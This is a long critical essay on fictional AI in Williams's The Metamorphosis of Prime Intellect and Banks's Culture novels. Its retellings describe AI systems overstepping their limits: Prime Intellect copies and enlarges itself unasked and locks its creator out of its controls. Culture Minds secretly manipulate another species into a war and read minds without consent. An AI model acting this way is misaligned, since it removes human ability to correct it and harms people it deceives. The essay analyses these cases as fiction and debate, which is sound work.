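A computer scientist named Lawrence builds Asimov's Three Laws so deeply into his machines that nobody can remove them without breaking the mind. A chip manufacturer pays for the largest machine, Prime Intellect, whose parts communicate instantly through an invented quantum phenomenon called the Correlation Effect. After a gunman shoots at a television monitor during one of their public appearances, Prime Intellect refuses to let Lawrence go back on stage. He orders it to cooperate, but it still refuses because the First Law outranks the Second, which leaves him annoyed but also very proud.

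The company then threatens to shut the project down within two months. Prime Intellect has been puzzling over the Correlation Effect in its spare time, and now has an urgent reason to explain it. Lawrence shows it some test data. In under a minute it produces a new theory of physics and learns to move matter at will.

This achieves the effects of nanotechnology without the tiny machines. Williams explains in *Technical Background* that he assumed the universe is a big computer, which a sufficiently clever mind could hack. In his first outline this took a couple of thousand years, but he later cut it to an afternoon.

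Lawrence tries to add safeguards. He tells the system to treat altering a person without permission as a serious violation of the First Law, second only to causing a death, and it accepts. It also accepts a ban on reading people's minds. Then he tries to forbid it from using technology on anyone's surroundings without permission, and it rejects the change because of an existing conflict with the First Law. He realises there is a hospital less than two kilometres away. He could still go down to the basement and cut the power, but he loves what he has made and can't do it.

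At the hospital, a 106-year-old cancer patient, Caroline Hubert, has received a massive overdose of morphine. Her nurse, AnneMarie Davis, has been stealing her painkillers, so her records show a tolerance for the drug that she doesn't have. Prime Intellect knows almost nothing about medicine. It sees doctors trying to start Caroline's heart, so it copies the rhythm of a healthy nurse's heart and squeezes Caroline's in time. It finds the syringe, identifies the morphine and removes it from her body molecule by molecule. Then, mainly because the healthy nurse has no tumours, it removes Caroline's.

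Caroline is still failing and the machine can't tell why. It needs more computing power, so it copies its own circuits into some spare silicon crystal, and about twenty minutes later it has a block ten times as powerful as the original. It reads a medical encyclopaedia and finds that she is simply old, and that the same thing will happen to everyone unless somebody prevents it.

Prime Intellect improves itself because the First Law forbids it to let people come to harm through inaction, and a more powerful machine can prevent more harm. It has no ambition, and nobody tells it to do this. Bostrom later described self-improvement as useful for almost any goal. Under the First Law, delay is also a violation, so Lawrence has no time to inspect the new version before it starts work.

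### What counts as a human

Prime Intellect ends ageing, death and want, and eventually moves everyone into a simulated universe. The characters call this the Change. Prime Intellect treats people much better than Williamson's humanoids do, and grants almost any request that doesn't harm someone else. The motto on Williams's page for the novel describes a future with no war, famine or sickness, "and nothing to do".

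Nearly six hundred years later, Caroline is young again and furious. She passes the time by arranging painful deaths for herself, under contracts that bar Prime Intellect from rescuing her until the last moment, even if she changes her mind. When she learns that Prime Intellect shut down about four hundred worlds of alien life, she makes a long journey to confront Lawrence.

He tells her that he opposed it. Williams has him explain that the aliens might one day have learned to do to humans what Prime Intellect had done to them: "A very small risk of a very great harm." Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude aliens, so Prime Intellect gave their lives no weight against that risk. Brennan killed the Martians on the same reasoning. Lawrence would like to correct the definition, but Prime Intellect locked him out of its controls while it was treating Caroline, so he can look at its mind but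 not change it.

He can see a set of ratios. For each possible action, Prime Intellect divides the harm that acting would cause under one of the Laws by the harm that not acting would cause. If the result is below one, it has to act. Speedy's brain also compared competing potentials, but Speedy was judging his distance from a pool of selenium, while Prime Intellect has to judge what a human being is when it no longer knows.

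Before the Change, Prime Intellect could recognise people by their bodies and DNA. Since then, some have become animals and others have given up bodies. It now seems to regard a human as a mind that began in a body and still has desires for Prime Intellect to satisfy. Caroline objects that this definition is circular, because the Laws tell it to serve humans and it identifies humans as whatever it serves.

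The hardest cases are people who have used Prime Intellect to rewire themselves. Lawrence has banned it from reading minds, but a person can order it to stimulate neurons one at a time and tell it which ones feel good. Some people find the right combination and never do anything else. Caroline drove AnneMarie to do this as revenge. If such people are no longer human, the Change has in effect killed them.

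Caroline sees that she can use this doubt. The ratio for undoing the Change stands at 4.6, and she begins talking to the machine:

| What Prime Intellect hears | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Caroline has not considered herself human since the Change | 3.8 |
| Some people might become human again, but probably not those like AnneMarie | 3.2 |
| Nobody returns from neural stimulation, and more people will try it as time passes | 2.8 |
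| Eventually everyone will | 1.4 |
| The Change will therefore cause more death than it prevented | 1.12 |
| Lawrence says that he agrees | 1.002 |
| Lawrence asks it to start stimulating his own pleasure centre | 0.999 |

Prime Intellect now has to undo the Change but doesn't have the resources, and its world collapses. Caroline and Lawrence wake up young and naked on an Earth with no other people.

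Caroline's argument is weaker than its effect suggests, because she assumes that anything that can happen will happen, given endless time. If one person in a thousand gave in each year, about 55 per cent would still be free after six centuries, and only about one in 22,000 after ten thousand years. But the yearly risk might fall as people learned to avoid the trap. If it halved every century, about 82 per cent would never give in. Caroline's own death contracts suggest a way to reduce the risk, since they let her bind Prime Intellect to ignore her later requests. Other people could have told it to refuse them neural stimulation, and renewed the instruction every few years.

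Prime Intellect rebuilt physics in a minute, so it should have noticed this. Williams can partly excuse the oversight, because Prime Intellect is unsure what makes someone human and might reasonably give weight to what humans tell it on the subject. But it still loses a debate that a careful reader could have won, which is the difficulty Campbell warned Vinge about.

### Williams on his own machine

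Williams later called the machine under-engineered in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*. It has no ethical system beneath the Laws and understands its purpose largely in terms of what people want at the moment. He thought Lawrence's real failure was to build something that stopped him from fixing what was wrong. Sledge had made the same mistake on purpose, to keep the humanoids out of worse hands, while Lawrence makes it because he never expected Prime Intellect to become so powerful.

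Even with a better machine, Williams would still have faced the question of what people should do for ever. Vinge hoped that growing intelligence would make a very long life worth having. Williams found this entirely unconvincing, partly because of what he had seen in casinos, where card counters who had completely mastered blackjack were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. He concluded that we enjoy solving a problem because solving it changes us, so a person with no room left to change would stop enjoying anything, and a larger mind would only delay this.

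He suggested "managed un-growth", perhaps a gradual forgetting or an occasional reset, and expected people to dislike any version that worked. It would also raise a version of the problem of Moravec's copies again, since someone who forgets enough of a long life may have no better claim to it than a stranger. Williams even allows that the empty Earth at the end may be Prime Intellect's attempt at a remedy, and that the machine may still be running and have arranged the hardship for the couple's benefit.

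He insisted that he liked technology and had no wish to join them there. When he wrote the novel, he didn't really agree with its gloomy view of what machines do to human purpose, which was one reason he never tried very hard to publish it. He later decided that the point was valid and he had no answer to it, and he named Iain Banks as another writer who struggled with it.

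## The Minds of Banks's Culture and where their values come from

Williams gave Prime Intellect three laws but no underlying values. The superhuman machines that run Iain M. Banks's Culture have no laws to obey, and they treat people well because they want to. Banks explained how they came to want this in *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), but much in his novels is hard to reconcile with his explanation.

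The theorists discussed in the last few sections had little influence on the Culture. In an email interview, Banks told Roberts (2014) that he had been imagining it since at least the 1970s. He read Moravec's *Mind Children* a year or two after it came out and was quite impressed, but couldn't recall getting any new ideas from it.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

A Mind is one of the artificial intelligences in charge of the Culture's starships and habitats. Banks compares a ship's Mind to a human brain and the ship to the body that carries it. The Mind is the important part, and no crew gives it orders.

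The largest ships, called General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of people. Each one knows everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do. Most people live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about ten million kilometres around, each with room for perhaps 50 billion. The Hub at the centre of the ring usually houses a Mind, which helps run transport, factories and repairs, directs traffic, connects calls and answers questions. *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, Norman's doctoral thesis on the series, quotes a description of one Hub that deals with the inhabitants through millions of humanlike bodies called avatars. In theory it could talk to everyone on the Orbital individually while running everything else.

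The ships don't need the humans aboard, or the drones, which are robots about as intelligent as humans. Banks jokingly puts the status of both "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The words imply very different arrangements, since a carrier owes its passengers a safe journey, while a pet gets affection but no say in where the household moves.

*The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska 2018) collects passages from *Excession* (1996) that show how wide the gap is between human and machine minds. Even a drone can check all its systems, scan its surroundings and think through its predicament in less than two seconds, and a month feels to it like a string of life sentences. Such speed alone is weak superhumanity in Vinge's sense, since a human with enough time could follow the same thoughts.

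The Minds seem to have the strong kind too. In their spare time they invent universes with different physical laws and live in them, a pastime they call Infinite Fun, which the novel describes as far beyond human wisdom. Banks doesn't elaborate, but he does print the messages the Minds send one another, which are witty, gossipy, devious and fairly easy to follow. Vinge preferred not to show superhuman characters directly, while Banks shows his and leaves out only their most difficult thoughts. This works surprisingly well, because readers who have enjoyed a ship's jokes are inclined to believe in the rest of its mind.

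### Wants instead of laws

For nearly all of the Culture's history, AIs have designed new AIs. Banks says they work within very broad limits. A Culture AI must want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and it must find its own existence and thinking rewarding.

Nothing on that list mentions human beings. Banks treats friendliness as a separate matter and makes only modest claims about it. He says real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with us, though programmers may be able to make this less likely. If they did stay, he thinks it "quite possible" that they would agree to help with the aims of the civilisation that made them. By 2010 he was a little more hopeful, and told Roberts that we might invent AIs "smarter and more decent than we are".

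Such loose limits make a Mind much harder to predict than one of Niven's protectors, because a wish to experience and understand could lead it to do almost anything. That unpredictability is useful to a novelist who wants machines with personalities, but it gives passengers on a Mind's ship less reason to feel safe.

It also means that a few AIs turn out badly. Banks says the Culture offers each one a choice of redesign with its cooperation, a more limited role than it would otherwise have had, or exile under supervision. He doesn't say how the Culture spots a bad Mind before it does damage, or what happens if a machine with the powers of a large state refuses all three. *The Player of Games* (1988) has a small-scale example in Mawhrin-Skel, a drone that has lost its place in the Culture's secret service, Special Circumstances. It blackmails a man into taking a mission, apparently to get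 itself reinstated. The example is uncertain, because, as Norman points out, the ending leaves it unclear whether the drone was using Special Circumstances or being used by it.

Norman raises the worry that a machine whose designers choose what it wants may be a slave that has learned to enjoy its work. He answers that a Culture AI is free to do something else. One drone spends centuries in a desert building sand sculptures, and even a busy Hub gives its duties only a fraction of its attention. He also cites a remark by Banks that machines can't suffer and that you can't exploit a calculator. This fits the unconscious computers that run the Culture's factories, which the 1994 essay also compares to calculators, but not the Minds, which suffer a great deal in the novels.

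Freedom to leave doesn't fully answer the worry either, because a Mind's designers influenced how much it would want to leave. But nobody chooses the desires they start life with. Evolution gave humans theirs regardless of whether we would enjoy having them, so a Mind whose makers wanted it to find life rewarding has arguably had a better start.

### Would a clever machine be bored?

In the essay, Banks considers what would motivate machines that copy themselves, known as Von Neumann machines after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how a machine might do this. Banks accepts that such a machine could continue until the universe consisted of nothing but its copies, but he asks why any intelligent being would want that, and where the fun would be.

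The argument is that interest comes from turning the unknown into the known. A universe filled with identical copies would have nothing unknown left in it, so an AI would think creating one mad, ludicrous and, worst of all, boring.

This argument works for a machine that wants to be interested. Banks says earlier in the essay that the Culture's designers build that desire into their AIs, so we have good reason to think that Minds wouldn't fill the universe with copies. But Banks extends the argument to "any self-respecting AI", as if a taste for novelty came automatically with intelligence, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. A machine that cared only about the number of its copies would have no reason to find the billionth one dull. If it could get bored, and boredom got in the way, it could remove that capacity, much as Egan's Peer altered himself to be blissfully happy carving table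 legs.

Curiosity isn't a complete safeguard. Infinite Fun takes place in simulated universes, which need computing power but not a varied galaxy outside. A Mind that loved these simulations enough might reasonably decide to turn a few thousand stars into computers, and that would satisfy its curiosity. To rule this out, Banks needs the Minds to enjoy the real universe in particular, or to care about the people in it.

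His second argument is better. He says von Neumann outbreaks do happen now and then, probably by accident, but something so single-minded won't last long against minds with wider interests, which would adjust its software a bit and make friends with it. This argument works even if some AIs don't find the idea boring, but only if the friendly minds already exist and are stronger. One machine needs only 37 doublings to become more than a hundred billion, roughly one for every star in the galaxy, so even if 999 AIs in a thousand found the idea tedious, somebody would still have to stop the other one. The Culture could do it, but a civilisation whose first AI had this goal would have no friendly minds to stop it.

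### The machines that leave at once

Banks returned to machine motives in *Look to Windward* (2000), which makes the boredom argument look even weaker. In the main passage, which Fetlińska quotes from the sixth chapter, the narrator reasons that people whose machines may soon outgrow them would be foolish to make machines that hate them. Civilisations therefore build something of themselves into their AIs, which "reflect the civilisational demeanour of their source species". Some of this character survives even though, as Norman notes from the same pages, the early AIs designed their own successors, occasionally without telling anyone.

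Some civilisations have tried to build minds with none of their own morality, loyalties or habits of thought, which the novel *Look to Windward* calls perfect AIs. All of these minds chose to Sublime, which in Banks's fiction means leaving the ordinary universe for a higher form of existence. Norman quotes the rule as "perfect AIs always sublime". Fetlińska's paraphrase is that they decide to go almost immediately, while *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, says they go immediately and without exception. The review adds that the Culture, more or less alone, takes this almost as a personal insult.

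Banks called the galaxy an inexhaustibly interesting playground for machines, yet machines with no upbringing leave it for the Sublime. They may not be curious, which would mean that a love of the unknown comes from a machine's makers rather than from its intelligence. Or they may be curious and find the Sublime more interesting. The Culture's Minds would then have the same reason to leave, so something other than curiosity must be keeping them in the galaxy.

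*Excession* suggests what that might be. In a passage that Norman quotes, the ideas of good, fairness and justice "just ceased to matter once one had gone for sublimation". A Mind that cares about justice should therefore refuse to go, because whatever arrived on the other side would no longer care about it. This is Bostrom's argument that agents guard their goals, and it fits the Minds much better than Niven's breeders, who ate the root without thinking. A perfect AI has no such moral concerns to lose. Banks told Roberts that Subliming was ultimately selfish, and that the Culture had put it off in order to stay and make the physical universe a better place.

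The rule that perfect AIs always Sublime still rests on an unstated assumption that these AIs have values. A mind with none would have no reason to Sublime or do anything else. A perfect AI must therefore want something, such as knowledge, pleasure or escape from its makers, and somebody must have put that desire there or failed to remove it. Banks seems to imagine that all minds want the same thing once their bias is removed, much as Lem imagined that every great mind would lose interest in war. He gives no more argument for this than Lem did. The rule may also be true only by definition, if engineers attribute any machine's decision to stay to leftover bias.

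All this makes the passage poor evidence about real machines, but it contains a good point about design. Builders who want a mind to stay and help have to make it partial to something, and its partialities will probably look a lot like theirs. People who are nervous about powerful AI might hope to build one that takes no side and has nobody's prejudices, but in Banks's galaxy that machine would be harmless and useless because it would leave.

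### A war for good reasons

*Excession* shows what can happen when Minds inherit a strong dislike of cruelty. The Affront are an expanding species who practise systematic sadism on their subject peoples and on their own females and young males. Some Minds have lost patience with them. When a black sphere, apparently older than the universe, appears at the edge of Culture space, these Minds manipulate the Affront into stealing mothballed Culture warships and trying to seize the sphere. The theft will give the Culture an excuse for a war to end the cruelty. The conspirators belong to the Interesting Times Gang, the informal group of Minds that is supposed to be managing the crisis.

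The critic Alan Jacobs writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that no Mind ever harms a person. That is hard to reconcile with this novel, in which the Affront kill a shy man who lives at the ship store because he likes to be alone. He would be alive if Minds hadn't arranged the raid. The conspirators hate what Minds generally hate, and they haven't gone mad or picked up some alien goal. They disagree with the other Minds about how long to wait and how many lies to tell, and broad limits on what a Mind wants don't settle those questions.

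The ship *Grey Area* goes wrong in a different way, by reading people's thoughts and memories without their permission. The Culture treats these as practically the only private property. The ship mainly targets people guilty of genocide, makes some of them suffer for what they did, and keeps a museum of torture instruments on board. The other ships are disgusted and call it *Meatfucker*, but they don't stop it, and Special Circumstances still gives it errands.

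The *Sleeper Service*, an enormous ship and one of the Culture's most powerful machines, has supposedly dropped out of that society altogether. The Interesting Times Gang wants it at the sphere, but it agrees to go only if a man named Byr Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to meet his former lover, Dajeil. She attacked him when he was unfaithful and has since lived in retreat on the ship, keeping herself pregnant for forty years. The ship had allowed the affair to develop and blames itself for how it ended. It wants to put things right between them, and it holds to its condition even during what may be the greatest emergency in the Culture's history.

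Fetlińska thinks that cases like this explain why the Minds take an interest in humans. They have emotions, depend on physical bodies, and love language and stories, so they can understand human beings and come to care about them. She quotes a ship that recalls having a duty to get to know the people aboard, and says that anyone in that position soon becomes fascinated by people. Ships swap news of former passengers, including whose careers flourished and whose dreams came to nothing.

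This explains attachment well, but it doesn't explain kindness. The Affront also have emotions, bodies and a language, and a sadist needs to understand his victims quite well. Something else has to direct that understanding toward kindness. In Banks's scheme that can only be what the Minds inherited, with some help from the company they keep.

### Lasting damage

The most sympathetic Mind in the series, the Hub Mind of Masaq' Orbital in *Look to Windward*, kills itself. The Culture had tried to reform the rigid caste system of a species called the Chelgrians by secretly helping a low-caste politician into power, which caused a short civil war that killed five billion. Quilan, a Chelgrian soldier whose wife died in the war, comes to the Orbital to destroy the Mind in revenge. This would also kill about a tenth of the people who live there.

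The Hub knows about Quilan's attack in advance because the dead officer whose recorded mind he carries in his head, to keep him on course, is a Culture spy. The Hub has been planning its own death for the same moment. Eight centuries earlier it was a ship called the *Lasting Damage* and fought in the Culture's war against the Idirans. It lost its twin, and it destroyed Orbitals that some of the inhabitants had refused to leave. Light from a star that exploded in that war is about to reach Masaq'. The Hub has arranged for a successor, made sure that nobody else will be hurt, and commissioned a symphony for the occasion. It offers to take Quilan with it, and they die together as the music ends.

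Wanting to live is the first desire on Banks's list, yet the Hub chooses to die, so the design evidently gives a Mind strong inclinations that experience can outweigh. A childless protector gives up on life, but the Hub dies even though it has tens of billions of people to look after and is fond of them. It takes great care to see that they'll be all right without it.

The Mind could presumably have edited out its guilt, as Inoshiro did in *Diaspora* after watching people die. Keeping the guilt reflects well on its character, because a Mind that could do terrible things and then delete its regret would be much more frightening, even if it were happier.

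*Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* treats the Mind's suicide as the novel's real criticism of the Culture. In this reading, the Culture's humans want to meddle in other societies because it makes their own lives feel meaningful. When it goes wrong, they are sad for a while, then forget or eventually die. The Minds carry out the meddling and have to live with the results, which they understand far better than any human could. The review expresses some reservations about this bleak message, and the evidence for it is a bit thin. Among a vast number of Minds, one old soldier finds its memories unbearable, and those memories are of a war the Culture voted to fight, not of secret meddling like that on Chel.

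### Who checks the Minds

In the passage on perfect AIs, Banks explains why the Minds are good. Their makers had every reason to build friendly machines, which in turn had every reason to build friendly successors. Even so, readers have long suspected that Banks simply assumes the Minds are good. Norman reports that one critic, Moira Martingale, called them guardian angels "hiding behind pseudoscience".

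The weak point is the first step, because having a reason to build a friendly machine is different from knowing how to build one. Good intentions weren't enough for Williams's Lawrence. The novels don't explain how anyone got the first Minds right. Banks said that the Culture's formation was much more troubled than its later manner suggests, but he never told that story. He admitted to Roberts that he had never worked out how much conflict there was in the Culture's early history.

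Jacobs raises a different doubt, asking why such clever Minds didn't foresee Chel's civil war. He suspects that they predict their own citizens well because those citizens speak a language Minds invented and take drugs Minds oversee, and that they predict everyone else much less well. Strange Horizons makes the simpler point that good intentions and enormous thinking power can't guarantee good results. Banks told Roberts much the same, saying that even with excellent statistics you never get it right every time. He added that the statistics include Chel after the war, so later interventions should be more careful. That's a reasonable defence of the Minds' intelligence, though it might not have satisfied Quilan.

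Jacobs is more disturbed that the Culture then sends an artificial assassin after one of the Chelgrians behind the plot. It kills him in a horribly painful way, then stays a while to watch the body in the sea. Nobody else is there, so the killing can't be a warning to others. Jacobs wonders whether something has gone wrong inside Special Circumstances. Banks's theory of inheritance allows the less comfortable answer that nothing has. If AIs take after the people who first made them, they may well have inherited a taste for revenge along with their sense of justice.

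In practice the Minds keep one another in order. They are roughly equal in power, so they can watch and resist each other as no human could, and each one cares what the rest think of it. An online essay, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, argues instead that the existing Minds rule by force and surveillance, and that the values of the founding Minds must be locked in for good. This would explain why the Culture keeps humans around, intervenes abroad so erratically and won't Sublime. According to a reply to the essay, the Culture regards every mind as inviolable and will not change one by force except in war.

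*Excession* mostly supports the reply. A civilisation that enforced its founders' values by strength would hardly put up with the *Grey Area*, or let the *Sleeper Service* do as it liked for forty years. But this tolerance also makes the control weak. A Mind that behaves badly becomes unpopular, which won't deter one that doesn't care about being liked. Reputation also does little to stop a conspiracy, since the members presumably think well of each other. *Look to Windward* hints at a second conspiracy when the Hub suspects that the mysterious aliens who equipped Quilan were really Culture Minds who thought their own civilisation was getting complacent.

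Minds cannot easily catch each other's mistakes when they all make the same ones. The Minds who planned the reform on Chel and the Minds who might have objected had the same low opinion of caste systems and nearly the same confidence in their own methods.

### What the humans can refuse

The Culture's people can vote, leave, and tell a Mind to stop listening to them, which it apparently does. But a Mind that raised you, taught you to speak and knows you better than your friends do has many ways to get you to agree. Banks says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour, which gives the guests little assurance of a real say in where they go.

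Consent counts for more when it concerns a person's own body and mind. The *Sleeper Service* carries people who have chosen to spend years in suspended animation, and it likes to arrange them in copies of famous paintings, but it always asks their permission first. The ban on mind-reading is stricter still, and the plot against Masaq' relies on the Hub obeying it. Quilan's employers also hid his mission from his own memory until he arrived, in case the Hub read his mind anyway. The Minds respect these limits even to their own disadvantage, although no human could make them do so.

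Dajeil's case is less clear. When she tells the ship's avatar that she doesn't want to see Genar-Hofoen, it curls up on its seat and protests that it brought him all this way just for her. It doesn't force her to meet him, but he is already aboard, and the ship had made getting him there a condition of its part in a galactic crisis. She eventually talks to him, and afterwards decides to have the baby. Nobody forced her to, but the Mind had kept her company for forty years and could probably influence her without force.

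## Daily life, death and politics in the Culture

Superhuman Minds run the Culture, but Banks thought a similar society could begin without them. He starts his argument with where the Culture's people live.

### Why rebels do well in space

On a planet, a government can surround a rebellious town, cut the roads and wait. Banks argues that this stops working once people live in ships and artificial habitats, which have to supply nearly all their own needs and can often move away. The government could still destroy a rebel habitat, but it would lose everything the habitat produced. Banks also reckons that if a ruler rounds up and kills a hundred rebels, there will be two or three hundred by the end of the day.

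Inside each habitat, people rely on one another and on the machinery that keeps them alive, so Banks expects them to share. He sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without". The Culture began about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and habitats from seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose alliance against the states and companies they had come from.

Banks's argument for anarchy is better than his argument for socialism. The crew of an old sailing ship also depended on one another in a hostile place, and they usually served under a captain who could flog them. Whoever controls a habitat's air could be a worse tyrant than any captain. Banks accepts that the rulers have sometimes won, but says the rebels need to win only once, which is true only if free habitats stay free. The most likely reason for them to stay free over nine thousand years is that the Minds took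 over the machinery and had no wish to exploit anybody.

### Six hundred Orbitals

The Culture's Orbitals are smaller versions of Niven's Ringworld, and Banks cheerfully admitted stealing the idea. A planet wastes nearly all its matter, because people use only the surface. Banks calculates that the mass of one Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area and room for up to 50 billion people.

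That makes room for 75 trillion people. The Culture's roughly 30 trillion people would fill 600 Orbitals, which would take two-fifths of an Earth to build. (Norman cites a little over 18 trillion, from *Consider Phlebas*, which is set early in the period.) Even with three-quarters of its surface under water, a full Orbital has about five hectares of land per person, nearly three times as much as Earth has now. The Culture builds Orbitals from stray comets and asteroids rather than taking planets apart, since an ordinary solar system usually has enough of them for at least one Orbital.

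The Culture has so much matter and energy that it has little to ration, and the narrator of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) dismisses money as a "crude, over-complicated and inefficient form of rationing". Banks also defended planning for societies that do have shortages. He compared the market to evolution, which tries everything and keeps what works. He argued that such a process is blind and makes no distinction between matter going unused and people suffering, while a planner can look ahead and choose a goal. He conceded that real planned economies had always lacked the constant and decisive participation of ordinary citizens, which he considered vital.

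A Hub can talk to everyone on an Orbital at once, so it could ask them all what they need. This answers the usual objection to planning, which is that no central office can find out what millions of people need. A human ministry has no such ability, so the novels give little support to Banks's more general claim about planning.

Some things stay scarce even in the Culture. In *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller is about to conduct a new work in a stadium. Anyone on the Orbital can have a perfect simulation of the concert, but people want to be there in person. To get tickets, they invite people they can't stand to dinner and even agree to go camping with them. The Hub is delighted that they have reinvented money. In *The New Atlantis*, Jacobs finds other shortages in *The Player of Games* (1988), whose hero, Gurgeh, is one of the Culture's best game-players. Gurgeh cheats in a match against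 a gifted girl, and he wants a woman who doesn't want him. Jacobs suspects that no society can be free of scarcity. He is probably right in that sense, though these shortages are much less serious than a shortage of food.

### Manners instead of laws

The Culture has no laws. When people behave badly, their friends stop speaking to them, they stop getting invitations, and sarcastic anonymous articles about them appear on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a slap-drone, a robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Gurgeh explains to a puzzled foreigner that people with slap-drones are also invited to few parties.

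In the Culture, a drone supervises a murderer for life. This is gentler than prison, but the murderer can't send the drone away, and most people would call lifelong supervision a sentence. Banks's essay doesn't mention a trial or an appeal. The Culture still uses force against offenders but has no written laws, which is acceptable as long as the machines never identify the wrong person.

People who crave power get elaborate games in which they can have it. If one of them sets off in a private starship to become the god of a less advanced planet, Contact, the branch of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, can follow and intervene.

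Anyone can call a vote on anything at any time. Humans and conscious machines have one vote each, and everybody who can reasonably claim to be affected may take part. Norman describes a dispute on Masaq' Orbital about the pylons of a cable-car system. The people living near the pylons voted first, but the argument went on, and eventually the whole Orbital was entitled to vote. The result can therefore depend on who counts as affected. When the Culture voted on whether to fight the Idirans, ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority declared itself neutral and left.

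Banks also thought the Culture could tell from people's private choices where it was going wrong. Almost anyone can change sex over about a year, so if life were better for men, the number of men would rise until people noticed and acted. Most people have glands that release drugs on command, without side effects or addiction. If the majority spent most of their time drugged, Banks says, society would know that something was wrong with reality. This second signal seems less reliable, because most of the people who needed to respond to it would be drugged.

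### Four centuries, then a star

A typical citizen grows up at a normal rate, spends three centuries with the body of someone in their mid-twenties, then ages faster and dies at 350 to 400. Friends usually gather for the funeral, and a drone sends the body into the core of the local sun. The body's particles take a million years to reach the sun's surface and shine, possibly long after the Culture has ended.

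Nobody in the Culture has to die, because people can choose biological immortality or have their personality copied into a machine. They can also go into Storage, a dreamless sleep, and leave instructions to be woken every century or whenever something interesting happens. QiRia, a character in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), has lived since about the time the Culture began and is still absorbed in sound and music, but he is very unusual. According to Norman, Banks told an audience that people would get bored and "will want to have an end".

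Prime Intellect won't let Williams's Caroline die for good, whereas people in Banks's Culture can die when they choose. That choice takes away most of the horror of a long life without Vinge's solution of making people superhuman. It also seems a more attractive cure for boredom than the deliberate forgetting that Williams proposed.

Oddly, though, nearly everyone dies at the same age. If 30 trillion people had each decided for themselves, many would surely have had enough by 150 and many others would still be enjoying themselves at 2,000. Yudkowsky, in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), couldn't understand why people in perfect health would choose to die after four centuries. One likely reason is that their bodies start to age at that point unless they do something about it, so only living longer requires a decision. Banks also says that the Culture considers it bad manners to pretend that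 death isn't natural, which comes fairly close to telling people when to die in a society that has manners instead of laws.

Another reason Banks gave was that people who lived for ever would take up a lot of real estate, but his own figures don't support this. By custom, each person gives birth to one child, so births roughly replace deaths. With 30 trillion people living about 400 years, about 75 billion are born each year and about as many die. If people stopped dying but kept to the custom, the Culture would need one and a half new Orbitals a year, and building them would take a thousand years to use up one Earth's worth of matter.

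The Culture respects people who choose a shorter life than it offers. In the novella "The State of the Art" (1991), a Contact agent named Linter decides to stay on Earth in the 1970s and has nearly all his enhancements removed, because he feels more alive there. Muggers stab him in the street. His colleague Diziet Sma could have him rescued within moments, but he raises a hand to stop her, and she lets him die. She thinks he has fallen for a myth that people tell themselves to make unavoidable suffering bearable.

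### Has the Culture had its singularity?

The Culture is certainly a post-singularity society if the term means only that superhuman minds have appeared. Norman argues that it is one, although Banks, asked about the singularity in 2011, replied, "I'll believe it when I see it."

Daily life in the Culture hardly changes, although Vinge expected superhuman minds to make the world change too fast for humans to follow. Families hand down aircraft through several generations. Engineers still make important discoveries, but few of these affect how people live. Banks expected this steady state to last for thousands more generations. Mark Twain would need more than a day or two to get used to an Orbital, but he would understand social occasions such as dinner parties. The Minds may well have gone through something like Vinge's singularity among themselves while keeping the humans' world much as the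 humans like it.

According to a passage in *Excession* that Norman quotes, the Culture could have Sublimed, leaving this universe behind, at any time in the past eight thousand years. Yudkowsky, in the discussion under his post, calls Subliming a later addition that makes nonsense of the early novels. He asks why neither the Culture nor the Idirans used it to win their war, if it was such an easy way to become vastly more intelligent. One reader replied that those who Sublime stop caring about this universe, so it wouldn't have helped. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why neither side built a much greater mind that stayed to fight.

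Another reader had a good explanation for how the Culture could stay recognisably human for thousands of years, even if many of its members didn't want it to. People and machines who want to transcend can leave, and once they have gone they no longer influence those who remain, so the Culture keeps losing the members who would have changed it.

### Horza's side

Banks introduced the Culture through one of its enemies, Bora Horza Gobuchul, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*. Horza is a shape-changer who works for the Idirans, a species fighting a holy war to bring others under the rule of their God. He doesn't share their religion. SelfAwarePatterns' *A reread of Consider Phlebas* (2025) explains that he is repelled by the Culture's dependence on machines and convinced that the machines will eventually turn on living things. He destroys a friendly AI that gets in his way, and still treats a drone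 as a mere mechanism after it saves his life.

Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, thinks that Horza complains about the machines but really wants a culture that gives life a deeper meaning. The Idirans are fanatics, but they are serious, whereas the Culture makes a joke of everything and gives its ships names like *No More Mister Nice Guy*. This captures what many readers dislike about the Culture, but it doesn't fit Horza very well. He doesn't believe in the Idirans' God, so their holy war can't give his life the meaning it gives theirs.

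Horza's fear of the machines deserves more respect. Nobody in the Culture could stop the Minds if they turned on people, and Horza can't know that they will still be looking after humans centuries later. But the Idirans are already conquering and killing other species, which makes them strange allies for someone worried about what machines might do. An Idiran soldier who refuses to accept Horza as an ally eventually fatally injures him. The Mind Horza was hunting survives and takes his name.

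### People who need to be needed

Yudkowsky has a different complaint, that the Minds have taken over the role of main character from humanity, though he grants that they mean well. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children are supposed to be the heroes of that book, but Aslan defeats the witch and could have led the armies without them.

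In *Consider Phlebas*, the Minds consult a few dozen people whose intuition is exceptionally good, but they don't need the other 18 trillion or so. Yudkowsky would prefer people to grow gradually into Minds, and is surprised that the Culture's citizens don't seem to get any cleverer as they age. He would keep superintelligences off people's "playing field" until people have grown up in this way.

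In *Look to Windward*, Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write a symphony as good as his. It says that it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement, just as climbers still enjoy reaching a summit they could have flown to. People have likewise kept playing chess since computers became better at it.

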